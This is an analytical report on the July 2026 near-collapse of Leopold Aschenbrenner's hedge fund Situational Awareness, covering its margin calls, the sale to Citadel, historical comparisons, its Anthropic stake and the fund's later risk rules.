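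No private buyer closed a deal for Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, although Warren Buffett and two partners made an offer. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's lenders and trading partners, because each feared what would happen if all of them sold at once. Fourteen of them put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. They sold its positions over the following year or so and got their money back, partly because they didn't have to sell right away.

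In Risk.net's *Lifetime achievement award*, Griffin admires LTCM's "ability to withstand unimaginable losses", since it had lost 90% of its equity before the banks took control. He attributes this partly to how it managed its cash and its agreements with lenders. Situational Awareness had far less leverage but lasted only until it had lost about two-thirds of its equity. How long a fund can survive losses depends on the terms of its loans as well as their size, and Situational Awareness's terms are private.

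Amaranth's exit was worse. The fund used futures and similar contracts to bet on the difference between natural gas prices in different months. The holder of such a contract puts down only a small deposit but must pay cash every day the contract loses value. Amaranth's positions were so large that it could not get out without moving prices against itself. Situational Awareness had much the same problem with its shares in smaller AI suppliers. A Senate inquiry later found that after one exchange told Amaranth to cut its positions, the fund moved much of its trading to a less regulated exchange.

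Amaranth lost $6.4 billion on natural gas, according to Herbst-Bayliss and colleagues. Ghose reports that it paid JPMorgan and Citadel $2.15 billion, equal to about a third of that loss, to take over its remaining energy trades. Situational Awareness's discount was a much smaller share of its loss, about 8% of $20 billion.

The most similar earlier failure is probably that of Sowood, a $3 billion fund that held corporate debt and hedged with short positions. In July 2007 its debt and its short positions both lost money, as the AI shares and the bets against software did in 2026. Lenders marked down the collateral and asked for more. Sowood lost more than half its value within the month, sold most of its portfolio to Citadel and returned the rest to its investors.

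Situational Awareness survived, unlike Sowood, mainly because it still had about $10 billion of assets, including private holdings outside the Citadel deal, and because many of its investors could not withdraw quickly.

In 2021 Citadel and another firm, Point72, invested $2.75 billion in Melvin Capital, which was losing heavily on a short position in the retailer GameStop. Melvin stayed independent and kept its portfolio, but it closed the next year. Citadel reportedly avoided a loss.

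### Why the banks got their money back

The collapse is most often compared with that of Archegos, but this is also the most misleading comparison when it comes to lenders' losses. The banks that financed Archegos lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. No bank has reported a loss on Situational Awareness, which apparently repaid its lenders in full.

Archegos managed Bill Hwang's personal fortune. US prosecutors said its positions peaked at more than $160 billion, backed by about $36 billion of equity, for leverage of roughly 4.5 times. That is close to the highest figures reported for Situational Awareness, so leverage alone can't explain the funds' different outcomes.

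The collateral each lender held matters more. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to accept a deposit of only 7.5% on many of Archegos's swaps, according to the inquiry the bank later commissioned. If $100 of shares backed by a $7.50 deposit fell 25%, the bank would be short $17.50. ViacomCBS, one of Archegos's largest positions, fell by half in a week.

Situational Awareness's lenders probably had about three times that much protection even at the end. On the figures above, the fund had $3.6 billion of equity against $16 billion of shares, or 22.5%. The same 25% fall would have left the banks short by $2.50 for every $100 of shares, and they might have recovered that from the fund's other assets. Archegos had no comparable private holdings to draw on.

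The banks also knew more this time. Archegos used swaps with several banks, so its name did not appear on public filings, and its staff lied to the banks about what it owned. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. Situational Awareness published its main US holdings every quarter, and by late July its lenders were checking on it every day. Each lender may still have had to rely on the fund to disclose how much it owed elsewhere. Semafor notes that some banks tightened their limits on such trades after Archegos, and Ghose thinks the memory of Archegos made the fund's prime brokers more cautious or more aggressive, depending on whose side one takes.

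The lenders to Situational Awareness worked with one buyer instead of competing to sell first. Archegos's banks, by contrast, discussed an orderly sale on a Thursday evening in March 2021 but did not agree on one. Some began selling large blocks of shares the next morning, and those that sold last, including Credit Suisse and Nomura, took most of the losses. Goldman came out nearly unharmed, which Ghose attributes as much to luck as to good judgment.

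The banks were lucky in 2026 too. Another fall as large as the one in the three trading days before the sale would have wiped out their cushion. Better collateral gave them enough time to find a buyer, but if Citadel had backed out on Thursday morning, they might have had to sell their shares in a falling market.

### The regulators' response

In August, the SEC subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. Dina reports that the commission asked for the messages about borrowing and the timing of the fund's trades, and told the banks to preserve any information they had on the fund. Hedgeweek, summarizing Reuters, adds that these were the trades that led to the margin calls.

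The commission has not explained what it is looking for. The messages could show whether the banks knew how much the fund owed to other lenders. The dates of the trades could show whether anyone used private knowledge of the fund's troubles to sell first. A spokesman for the fund said regulators would naturally examine a fund with high returns or a dramatic loss, and promised to cooperate.

Central banks have focused on the lenders. Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures* reported that in September the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were asking global banks about their exposure to trading firms such as Jane Street and Citadel Securities (which Griffin co-founded and which is separate from Citadel). Jane Street's $15 billion loss in July was the main reason for the inquiries, and the near-failure of Situational Awareness added urgency. The regulators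 wanted to know how exposures change during the day, because a bank that adds up its risks only in the evening can miss a dangerous position before then. The Bank of England had already been examining London prime brokers, whose lending against Asian shares grew quickly during the AI boom.

JPMorgan stopped lending to the fund after the losses, but other large banks kept it as a client. There is no public sign that the SEC had brought charges by early December 2026, or that Congress had held a hearing or proposed a law in response to the collapse. That may be because the losses fell on wealthy investors and the banks needed no rescue.

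## The private holdings and the $400 million investment

After Citadel took most of its listed shares, Situational Awareness owed its banks nothing and still owned stakes in private companies, worth roughly $8 billion based on press reports of the fund's size. The largest stake, in the AI developer Anthropic, was worth about $5 billion, according to the Financial Times. The fund also owned parts of Fluidstack, which builds AI data centers, and MatX, which designs AI chips.

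Aschenbrenner chose to start a hedge fund rather than a venture capital fund in 2024 because he thought only the most liquid markets were large enough for the investments his forecast called for. In 2026, the fund survived because of its private holdings, the part of his portfolio most like venture capital.

### How a fund values private shares

A listed share gets a new price every few seconds, but the best evidence of a private company's value is usually the price investors paid in its latest funding round. If a startup sells new shares at $50, a fund with 10 million older shares will value them at up to $500 million. It may choose a lower figure because new shares often carry the right to be repaid first. That value can stay the same for months, until another round or a private sale gives the manager a reason to change it. An auditor normally checks it once a year.

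The buyers in a funding round may also know each other well. The database Startup Intros lists Aschenbrenner and Jane Street as leading a $500 million round for MatX in February 2026. Jane Street is an investor in Situational Awareness, and the round's other participants included the Collison brothers, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who were the fund's main early backers. These investors paid real money, but they are a small group with similar views about AI, so the price they paid is a poor guide to what an outsider would have paid in the last week of July.

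The reported 67% loss depends partly on these estimates. If fund equity fell from $30 billion to $10 billion, $8 billion of the remainder was the estimated value of private holdings. Valuing those holdings 20% lower, the discount at which the fund offered its Anthropic shares that week, would have reduced equity to $8.4 billion and made the July loss 72%. That discount is probably too large, because accounting rules call for the price in an orderly sale, not an overnight one. Anthropic's later listing at a much higher price also suggests that the fund had not overvalued its largest stake.

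### Why private holdings count for little with a margin lender

A bank that makes margin loans wants collateral it can sell within hours, so it normally compares the loan only with the listed securities it holds. For this reason, Brown argues that no prime broker would have lent against the fund's Anthropic shares.

Just before the sale, the equity behind the fund's listed shares was an estimated 22.5% of their value. Including the private holdings, the fund's equity was $11.6 billion, or 48% of its $24 billion of assets. With a few months instead of hours, the fund could easily have paid all its debts.

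Private holdings start to matter to a lender when a fund can't meet a margin call in cash. The lender can then sell the fund's listed shares. If they don't raise enough, the fund still owes the difference and would have to sell private stakes to buyers who know how badly it needs the money.

### The attempt to sell Anthropic shares

Aschenbrenner briefly considered selling shares in Anthropic, Fluidstack and MatX to meet the margin calls, according to *断臂求生后重返投资 “AI股神”的对冲基金再出手押注4亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The Anthropic stake was the obvious one to sell because it was large and many investors wanted the shares. But Anthropic has the right to approve transfers of its private shares, so the fund couldn't hold an open auction and could approach only existing shareholders.

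Dina names four firms that Situational Awareness approached on Wednesday, July 29: the venture capital firm Sequoia, the investment firms Greenoaks and XN, and DFO Management, which invests Michael Dell's fortune. The firms had 12 hours to accept. 金融界 reports that Neil Mehta, the founder of Greenoaks, and Gaurav Kapadia, the founder of XN, were also investors in Situational Awareness. A low price would have helped their firms but hurt their own investments in the fund.

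Roytburg, citing Bloomberg, puts the shares on offer at $3.5 billion. If $3.5 billion was their value before the 20% discount, the fund would have received $2.8 billion. If it was the discounted price, the shares were worth nearly $4.4 billion. Either way, the fund was offering most of its Anthropic stake.

The Greenoaks group worked on the purchase overnight, but the deal fell apart. The likeliest reason is that the fund no longer needed it. It had been negotiating the sale of its listed shares at the same time, without telling the bidders for the Anthropic stake, and by Thursday morning it had a deal with Citadel that would repay the banks. (Dina's article also circulated under a headline that the fund had sold its Anthropic stake. Roytburg reports that it kept the stake, and so do later accounts.)

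The next table compares the two sales, assuming that the Anthropic shares were worth $3.5 billion before the discount and that Citadel bought all $16 billion of listed shares.

| | Selling Anthropic shares | Selling the listed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the discount | $0.7 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Cash raised | $2.8 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Debt left | $9.6 billion | none |
| Listed shares left | $16 billion | none |
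| Private holdings left | $4.5 billion | $8 billion |

Selling the Anthropic shares would have cost less, and the fund would have kept its listed shares for the rebound that began that morning. But it would still have owed $9.6 billion. If the listed shares had fallen another 25%, to $12 billion, the equity behind them would have been $2.4 billion, or 20% of their value. That is slightly worse than the position Aschenbrenner was trying to escape, and he would have had far less left to sell.

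### The letter to investors

Aschenbrenner also told investors in the letter reporting the 67% loss that the fund's short positions were gone. He wrote of coming close to a permanent loss of capital, but the loss on the shares that Citadel bought was already permanent, because the fund no longer owned them when prices rose on Thursday and Friday.

Aschenbrenner took full responsibility and offered investors individual phone calls the following week, when, as Roytburg points out, he was supposed to be on his honeymoon. He also promised to stop financing investments with bank loans and to change how he built the portfolio and managed risk, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner commits to rebuilding after Situational Awareness suffers sharp July drawdown*. He said he would keep investing in listed shares.

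Sources differ on the date of Aschenbrenner's letter. Roytburg, citing The Wall Street Journal, gives Thursday, July 30, while 金融界 quotes a letter from Friday, July 31, in which Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund must always be able to keep going after losses and that nearly all his own money was in it. He may have written twice, or one account may have the date wrong. Thursday is the better date for the letter with the 67% figure, because Roytburg directly links that figure to the Thursday letter.

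### $400 million for Source Foundry

On Tuesday, August 4, five days after the sale to Citadel, Situational Awareness completed a $400 million investment in a private company. Bloomberg first reported the investment without naming the company, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness resumes investing with $400m private company bet*. The fund had put $100 million into the same company in July.

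The Journal soon identified the company as Source Foundry, a startup trying to develop a simpler, cheaper and faster way to make chips. Investing.com's *Situational Awareness invested $500 million in chip startup Source Foundry* (2026) reports that neither the fund nor the startup responded to requests for comment. Sequoia, which also backs Source Foundry, declined to confirm the fund's investment.

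Situational Awareness paid the $400 million to Source Foundry, though some headlines could give the impression that the fund had raised it. Stanciuc, for instance, wrote that the fund was "back with $400M". The payment was 4% of the roughly $10 billion the fund had left, and the two investments together came to 5%. If the fund had $15 billion left, as The Next Web's figures imply, the percentages would be 2.7% and 3.3%.

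The investment valued Source Foundry at $5 billion, according to Webrazzi's *Source Foundry, 5 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 400 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* (2026). The $400 million bought 8% of the company if that valuation includes the new money, or 7.4% if it doesn't. The price of the July shares is unknown, so the fund's total stake is too.

Stephanie Zhan, a partner at Sequoia, explained the case for Source Foundry by describing a "chip wall". She said that demand for AI grows exponentially, but chipmaking capacity grows only linearly because it depends on industrial equipment. The company plans to get around this by using different physics in the manufacturing process.

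The 2024 essay made a similar argument about shortages, but Source Foundry is a different kind of investment from Micron or SanDisk. Those companies made extraordinary profits because memory was scarce, while Source Foundry hopes to profit by making chips more plentiful. It could fail even if AI demand grows as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, because its process might not work at industrial scale.

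The two sides had probably settled most of the terms of the $400 million investment before the collapse, although the timing made it look like a bold return to the market. Investors rarely negotiate a purchase that large from scratch between a Thursday and the following Tuesday, and Aschenbrenner got married that weekend. The fund may even have been obliged to pay. If it could still have withdrawn, Aschenbrenner chose to put the money into shares he couldn't easily sell, within days of telling investors that the fund must be able to withstand losses.

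The $400 million most likely came from the sale to Citadel, which left the fund with an estimated $2 billion after it repaid the banks. The fund could also have sold some of the listed shares that Citadel didn't take. New money from investors is a less likely source. Aschenbrenner's appeal for cash from August 1 fell short of his hopes, according to StrictlyVC's *Anthropic’s AI models are also behaving badly*, which cites Bloomberg. A new bank loan would have broken the promise in his letter. The fund's cash balance at the time is unknown.

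The earlier $100 million is a little harder to understand, since the fund was short of cash in July. The explanation depends largely on the date it paid, which is also unknown. The sum was under 1% of the fund's estimated debts in late July, so keeping it would not have prevented the sale.

### The investors and their right to withdraw

Most of the fund's investors were wealthy people and family offices (firms that manage one family's money) in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some were close to Aschenbrenner. Roytburg reports that the Collison brothers spent hours at his offices on the night he negotiated with Citadel.

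金融界 reported no sign of large withdrawals as of August 6. This is weak evidence of investors' loyalty, because PYMNTS, citing the Journal, had reported in 2025 that many of them had agreed to lock up their money for years. The exact terms are private, so it is not known exactly how long the lock-ups last, how many investors accepted them or whether they cover money that arrived in 2026.

How much reason investors had to be angry depended on when they joined. The table shows their results for three starting dates, based on the fund's reported returns.

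| Invested at | Result by July 31 | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| New Year 2026 | 78% to 80% gain | none |
| End of May | 52% loss | 108% |
| End of June | 67% loss | 203% |

The lock-ups mattered because most of the fund's assets were by then hard to sell. After the Source Foundry investment, it would have had about $8.4 billion in private companies and $1.6 billion in cash. If investors who owned a fifth of the fund had all asked for their money, it would have owed them $2 billion and had to sell private shares again. Even though the fund had paid off its banks, its investors could have caused a second run without the lock-ups.

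Within days of the sale, technology and venture capital investors tried to put money into the fund, but it told them it was not accepting any, according to Hedgeweek's *Silicon Valley investors still backing Aschenbrenner despite hedge fund turmoil*. That seems odd, because Aschenbrenner had asked for money less than two weeks earlier.

But the two offers were very different, because money that arrived in late July might have gone straight to the banks, while in August it would have bought part of a debt-free fund with a large stake in Anthropic. Existing investors had a reason to keep newcomers out. If the fund was valuing its Anthropic shares at an old price that was below their real value, new investors would have received part of the gain without paying for it.

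### Anthropic's listing and the conflict of interest

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, above its expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, up 17%. Lutz (2026) reports in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* that Aschenbrenner still held the fund's early stake.

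The fund's gain has to be estimated. In July investors were valuing Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion, according to The Currency's *How Wall Street sussed out that Situational Awareness was on the ropes*. If the fund's $5 billion figure was based on that valuation, the fund owned about 0.5% of the company. The last row uses the $1.6 trillion valuation at the end of the first week, from Dina (2026), *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*.

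| Date | Value of Anthropic | Estimated value of the fund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | about $1 trillion | $5.0 billion |
| Offering price of $83 | $1.5 trillion | $7.5 billion |
| First close at $97.17 | about $1.76 trillion | $8.8 billion |
| End of the first week | $1.6 trillion | $8.0 billion |

These estimates ignore the new shares Anthropic issued in the offering, which would slightly reduce the fund's percentage. If the $5 billion figure was based on an older, lower valuation, the stake and the gain were both larger.

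A $3 billion gain would equal 30% of the $10 billion the fund had after the sale to Citadel, but only 10% of the $30 billion that Lutz says the fund told investors it lost in July. If the loss was closer to $20 billion, the gain would offset about 15% of it. Early shareholders usually cannot sell until months after a listing, so the fund may not have been able to turn the gain into cash.

The fund's investors were lucky that July's overnight sale failed. The sale would have brought in $2.8 billion for $3.5 billion of shares, which were worth about $5.25 billion at the offering price.

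Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The couple met at the FTX Future Fund. Just before Anthropic's listing, wallstreetONLINE's *Kurz vor dem Anthropic-IPO* (2026) called the company the most important position in Aschenbrenner's fund and raised the marriage as a compliance problem.

Balwit's job as Anthropic's chief of staff creates a conflict of interest, because her husband's fund owns billions of dollars of the company's shares. Someone in her role could learn about Anthropic's revenue, new models or large contracts before the public does. Anthropic's orders for chips and data centers can also affect the share prices of suppliers in which the fund invests. US law generally prohibits trading on important confidential information, including information from a spouse. The conflict became more direct in July, when Balwit's then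 fiancé needed Anthropic's approval to sell the fund's shares in the company. There is no evidence that Balwit had any part in that decision, passed on confidential information or influenced the fund's trades.

Investment firms often manage such conflicts by barring the conflicted person from decisions about the stock or by requiring a compliance officer to approve each trade. Neither Situational Awareness nor Anthropic is known to have said publicly whether it uses these safeguards, and neither responded when Roytburg asked for comment for an article about the wedding.

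## How the fund was run from August to November 2026

After the July crisis, Situational Awareness had no bank debt, and Aschenbrenner spent the next four months hiring staff and buying listed shares and options again. The main source for this period is a 167-page letter he sent to investors on November 24. Most of it is about the future of AI, but it also gives the fund's results through September and describes its new approach to risk. The Wall Street Journal reported the results the next day, and a stock analyst later posted the whole letter online (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*).

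### Results through September

The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year. This matches the earlier figures, since $100 invested at New Year had grown to $539 by the end of June, and a 65% loss reduces that to about $189.

That is a gain of about 6% over August and September from the $178 left after July, although rounding in the July figure means the gain could have been from 4% to 8%. Aschenbrenner said at the end of July that the fund was up 80% for the year, which would make the gain about 5%.

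Someone who invested $100 on July 1 had $35 at the end of September and needed a gain of 186% to break even. The earlier investor also lost 65% in the quarter but had $439 of profit to absorb the loss.

Investors as a group may even have lost money in 2026. The fund's net assets were just over $100 million when it started in November 2024 and more than $4 billion at the beginning of 2026, according to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, an article from the Chinese company Tencent. An 88.5% gain on $4 billion is about $3.5 billion. Money invested at the end of June lost 65%, so $5.5 billion invested then would have cancelled the whole gain.

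A lot of money does seem to have arrived late. A 439% gain would have turned January's $4 billion into less than $22 billion, but press reports suggest that investors had about $30 billion in the fund at the end of June. New money would explain some of the difference, though the January figure could also have been closer to $5 billion. 晓静 puts the fund's size in June at nearly $40 billion, but the article doesn't call this net assets, unlike the January figure, so it probably includes borrowed money.

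### The September 30 filing

The fund's 13F filing for September 30 listed $1.58 billion of holdings, 92% less than the $20.24 billion listed in June. The table shows the shareholdings described in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, which summarizes a CNBC report.

| Company | Value on September 30 | Change in October |
|---|---|---|
| SharonAI | more than $440 million | −58% |
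| CleanSpark | $39 million | no figure |
| IREN | $21 million | −41% |
| Bitdeer | $20 million | no figure |
| Fermi | $11 million | no figure |

SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing, accounted for more than four-fifths of these shares. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) lists SharonAI among the fund's holdings from before the collapse, so it may be one of the stocks that Citadel didn't take rather than a new purchase.

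The five stakes added up to about $530 million, a third of the total. Most of the remaining $1.05 billion was probably call options. The filing listed calls on Nebius, SanDisk, Bloom Energy and an exchange-traded fund of memory companies, again at the value of the shares they covered.

If the fund had between $10 billion and $15 billion, the filing covered only a tenth to a sixth of it. The filing didn't include the fund's largest holding, Anthropic, because it was still a private company on September 30. Cash and most foreign shares were also missing. 晓静 names the Asian memory makers SK Hynix and Kioxia among the fund's investments but doesn't specify how much of either the fund held after July.

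### The autumn call options

CNBC was the first to report, on September 11, that the fund was trading again. Its sources said the fund was buying options on AMD, Bloom Energy and CoreWeave, according to International Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to the Market After Situational Awareness' Rout* (2026). Of the three, only Bloom is on Hedgeweek's list of the calls the fund held at the end of September. The fund may have sold its AMD and CoreWeave options within three weeks, or the list may be incomplete.

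An out-of-the-money call gives the right to buy a share for more than its current price. Suppose a share costs $100 and its volatility is 80% a year. The right to buy it for $130 within three months costs about $7 under the standard pricing formula. At first, a 1% rise in the share price raises the call's value by about 4.7%, as it would for a position with 4.7 times leverage.

The table compares the call with $7 of equity in a margin account at the same leverage, ignoring interest.

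| Share price after three months | Value of the call | Equity in the margin account |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $20 | $23.50 |
| $125 | nothing | $15.20 |
| $100 | nothing | $7 |
| $75 | nothing | owes the lender $1.20 |

The margin account does better in three of the four rows, but only if the lender doesn't demand more cash along the way. If the share dipped to $90, the equity would fall to about 12.5% of the position, and a lender that required 15% would demand more. The owner of the call would not have to add cash, but the call can expire worthless even if the share rises, as it does in the second row after a 25% gain in three months.

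The filing doesn't give the exercise prices or expiry dates of the fund's calls, so it is not clear how far out of the money they were. The total does limit how much the fund could have spent on the calls it held on September 30. If they covered $1.05 billion of shares, three-month calls would have cost about $75 million at the terms in the example, or $170 million if the exercise price equaled the market price. Year-long calls could have cost twice as much, but even losing that entire amount would have reduced the fund's value by about 3%. The fund may have bought more calls after September 30.

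The timing was poor. On the same assumptions, a three-month call on Nebius bought at the end of September with an exercise price equal to the market price would have lost about 90% of its value by the end of October, when the stock was down 35%. Hedgeweek notes that the fund may have sold its positions before the fall, but no reliable report gives the outcome.

### October and November

The companies in the filing fell much further than the chip industry as a whole. The Philadelphia semiconductor index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). It had lost 21% in July alone.

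The fund's results for October and November are not public. If it kept its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them in October. Adding $170 million for worthless call options brings the loss to about $425 million, or 3% to 4% of a $12 billion fund. Foreign shares may have added to the loss, and Hedgeweek reports that SharonAI's stock fell another 11% in the first half of November. A fall of similar size in the index nearly destroyed the fund in July, but in the autumn it had no lenders who could force it to sell.

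Aschenbrenner called the October fall "radical" and said the investments available in late November had "the highest potential return we have seen in the lifetime of the fund", according to BigGo Finance. He had written something similar on July 24, six days before the sale to Citadel.

### New rules, new staff and a different mix

Dina, citing CTech, reports that Aschenbrenner had stopped borrowing and suspended short selling by the time of the November letter. He was also looking for an experienced chief risk officer. A person in that job measures how much the fund could lose and, if the job has real authority, can order the portfolio managers to sell. The fund was still not accepting new money.

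Kimberly Summe joined as chief compliance officer, one of 20 people hired during the year. Hedgeweek puts the staff at about 30, up from eight in a June regulatory filing. According to 晓静, the fund's spending on Anthropic's Claude reached an annual rate of $23 million and was down to about $18 million by mid-November. The lower rate is roughly $600,000 per employee. Anthropic was also the fund's largest investment.

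The compliance chief fills an obvious gap because Aschenbrenner is married to a senior Anthropic employee. A risk officer matters more for the fund's survival, and the fund was still looking for one in late November.

After Anthropic went public, about 70% of the portfolio was in listed companies and 30% in private ones. BigGo Finance reports that this was the reverse of the mix in August. Anthropic's listing could account for nearly all of the change, so the fund may not have sold many private stakes to buy shares that were easier to sell.

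If the fund had $12 billion in August, with $5 billion in Anthropic and $3.4 billion in other private companies, including Source Foundry, 70% of it would have been in private companies. Anthropic then went public, and the stake was worth about $7.5 billion at the offering price. If nothing else changed, the fund would have had $14.5 billion, with 23% of it in private companies.

The Anthropic stake would then have been about half the fund. The fund probably couldn't sell it yet, so much of the "listed" 70% may have been almost as hard to sell as before. On November 25, Anthropic's shares traded as low as $73.85, 11% below the offering price. A fall of that size would have reduced the value of the fund in this example by nearly 6%.

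Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund might reduce its stake in Anthropic, as it would with any other stock. But he also wrote that he would make Anthropic the largest position "by some margin" even if he were starting with an empty portfolio, so the fund's concentration in it is at least partly a choice.

### The plans for "Situational Awareness 2.0"

Five days before the letter's date, Hedgeweek summarized a Financial Times report that Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0". He had talked to banks about borrowing again and was considering raising outside money in 2027, but had not settled either plan.

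Within four months of promising in July to stop financing investments with bank loans, Aschenbrenner was talking to lenders. The talks are consistent with the letter, which describes a pause. He wrote that he expected to sell short again one day and might borrow again, at lower levels than before. But the talks change the meaning of his promise, which investors could reasonably have taken as permanent.

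One of the banks was Jefferies, which had earlier refused to lend to the fund because of concerns about its hedging. The July collapse showed that those concerns were justified. The fund was also working with Clear Street, a smaller brokerage. If Jefferies lends to the fund, the loan terms will help show whether the hedging has improved, because a lender can see positions that the public can't.

Aschenbrenner had also talked to investors about the relaunch, but their replies don't appear to be public. Early investors have more reason to agree to it than late ones. Someone who joined on July 1 needs the fund to nearly triple to break even, which will take a long time without borrowing. But another large loss would be even harder to recover from. Money from new investors in 2027 could help the fund pay withdrawals without selling private stakes. Those investors would also share the cost of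 any mistakes in how the fund values those stakes.

### What the rule against existential risk would require

Aschenbrenner summed up his new approach in the letter as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." In November the fund had no debt and no short positions, so it couldn't owe lenders more than it owned, which is the narrowest version of this rule. The rule would be harder to keep if the fund borrowed or sold short again.

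According to 晓静, the letter described a July portfolio with long positions of about 1.6 times the fund's equity and short positions about equal to its equity. These figures are consistent with press reports of leverage of three to four times if the private stakes are excluded. If the reported $45 billion of assets were all long positions, equity was about $28 billion. Excluding the $8 billion of private stakes leaves $37 billion of listed shares and $28 billion of short positions on $20 billion of equity, which is leverage of 3.25 times.

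A 10% fall in every share price would have cost the fund only 6%, so the portfolio looked cautious on paper. A 30% fall in the shares it owned and a 19% rise in the shares it had bet against would produce the 67% loss. Aschenbrenner had shorted Micron to protect his investments in SK Hynix and Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did. Software and outsourcing companies he had shorted rose 30% to 50%.

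(The Micron short is hard to square with the June filing, which listed $5.6 billion of long exposure to the company. The fund may have had a larger short position that the filing left out, or it may have switched sides in July.)

A rule for surviving when "totally wrong" should therefore assume that long and short positions lose money at the same time. Limits based on the worst previous loss would have been too loose. BigGo Finance reports that a Morgan Stanley index that tracks recent winners against recent losers fell 17.4% in four trading days, which the brokerage BTIG called the index's worst such fall on record.

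The next table shows the most leverage a fund that holds only listed shares and has no short positions could have without facing a margin call. This limit depends on how far the shares fall and how much equity the lender requires.

| Fall in share prices | Lender requires 15% | Lender requires 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.23 times | 1.83 times |
| 50% | 1.74 times | 1.54 times |
| 80% | 1.20 times | 1.16 times |

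The fall in the first row is roughly what several of the fund's main holdings lost in July, so it hardly counts as being totally wrong. An 80% fall is a better test of that. The Nasdaq Composite lost 78% between 2000 and 2002, even though investors who had expected the internet to become enormously important were right. To pass that test, the fund could borrow no more than about 20 cents for every dollar of its own, and the private stakes shouldn't count towards that dollar. Borrowing "at lower levels" could still be far too much. Even without short positions, long positions of 1.6 times equity would lead to a margin call after a fall of about 56%.

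Limiting debt would not be enough to protect the investors. If a $14.5 billion fund had no debt and all its holdings fell 80%, it would be left with $2.9 billion and would have to grow fivefold to recover. It would survive, but many investors would leave as soon as their lock-ups allowed, and the manager might not earn a performance fee for years. If the rule is also meant to prevent that, the fund has to own something other than AI companies. To lose no more than half its value if those companies fell 80%, it could put at most 62.5% of its money into them and would have to keep the rest in cash or short-term government debt.

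A limit on single companies would be the hardest for Aschenbrenner to accept. If Anthropic was half the fund, its collapse could cost investors half their money even if the rest of the AI industry did well. A 20% cap would reduce the possible loss to a fifth of the fund, but he would have to sell more than half of the fund's stake in a company he considers cheap.

The cash reserve also has to cover payments that don't shrink when markets fall, such as salaries, computing bills, and a promise to invest another $400 million in a startup. Withdrawals do shrink, since an investor who owns a tenth of the fund is owed a tenth of whatever is left. Options need a yearly budget too, because a fund that spends 5% of its value on calls every quarter loses about 19% in a year if they all expire worthless, even without a margin call.

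## Does the collapse count against the AI forecast?

The fund's strategy depended on four separate claims, and much of the commentary on its collapse treats them as one.

| Claim | Best evidence | What the July loss shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI will advance very fast | what new models can do | almost nothing |
| Fast progress requires vast infrastructure | spending on chips, power and data centers | almost nothing |
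| Suppliers' shares were too cheap | several years of profits, compared with the price paid | a little, mostly about June's prices |
| The fund's positions were small enough to survive a bad month | a bad month | they were not |

An event is evidence against a claim only if it was less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will advance as fast as Aschenbrenner expects. Suppose also that chip stocks had a 3% chance of a month as bad as July if he is right and a 4% chance if he is wrong. After July, that person should lower their estimate from 60% to 53%. These percentages are invented, but the chances of such a month should be similar in both cases, because investors can panic about interest rates or high prices whether or not AI is advancing quickly.

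The size of the fund's loss adds no information about AI. With the same long and short positions, the same price moves would have caused a 67% loss in any industry.

The 439% gain doesn't show whether the forecast is right either. SanDisk's shares soared because memory was scarce, and a shortage only requires demand to grow faster than factories can increase production. That could happen even if AI were popular but had nearly stopped improving.

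AI spending is better evidence about the infrastructure claim. Goldman Sachs expects worldwide AI investment to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* (Cassidy, 2026). Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essay that it would pass that level by 2027.

Whether the shares were too cheap depends on when an investor bought. The fund first bought SK Hynix at about 180,000 won a share, according to *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (凤凰AI研究院, 2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng. The price peaked at about 2.9 million won and then lost nearly two-thirds of the gain, which leaves it at roughly 1.1 million. At that price, the fund's first shares were still worth about six times their cost, but an investor with the same opinion of AI who bought at the peak had lost more than 60%.

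### The case that only the borrowing was wrong

Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, published a careful version of this argument on August 10 (summarized in Knab 2026, *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*). He objects to borrowing so much to bet on such an uncertain AI forecast. He doesn't dispute the forecast itself, and he concedes that Aschenbrenner knows more about AI than he ever will.

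Damodaran says an investor with conviction believes three things: that their estimate of a company's value is better than the market's, that the price will correct, and that it will do so while they still hold the shares. Debt undermines the third belief because lenders can force a sale before the price corrects, which he calls "truncation risk". An investor forced to sell loses the position and any chance of profiting from it if the forecast later comes true.

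He thinks the danger is greatest with young companies, whose value lies mostly in profits far in the future and whose prices may take years to correct. He valued SpaceX at about $100 a share and would buy it at that price as one of many holdings, but never as his largest.

The rebound after the sale to Citadel seems to support Aschenbrenner. *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the shares the fund had sold rose 15% to 29% soon afterward, and describes the fund as right about the direction but failing just before the recovery. However, chip stocks lost another quarter of their value in October and November. With less debt, the fund would have had an easier July but could still have lost a lot of money by December.

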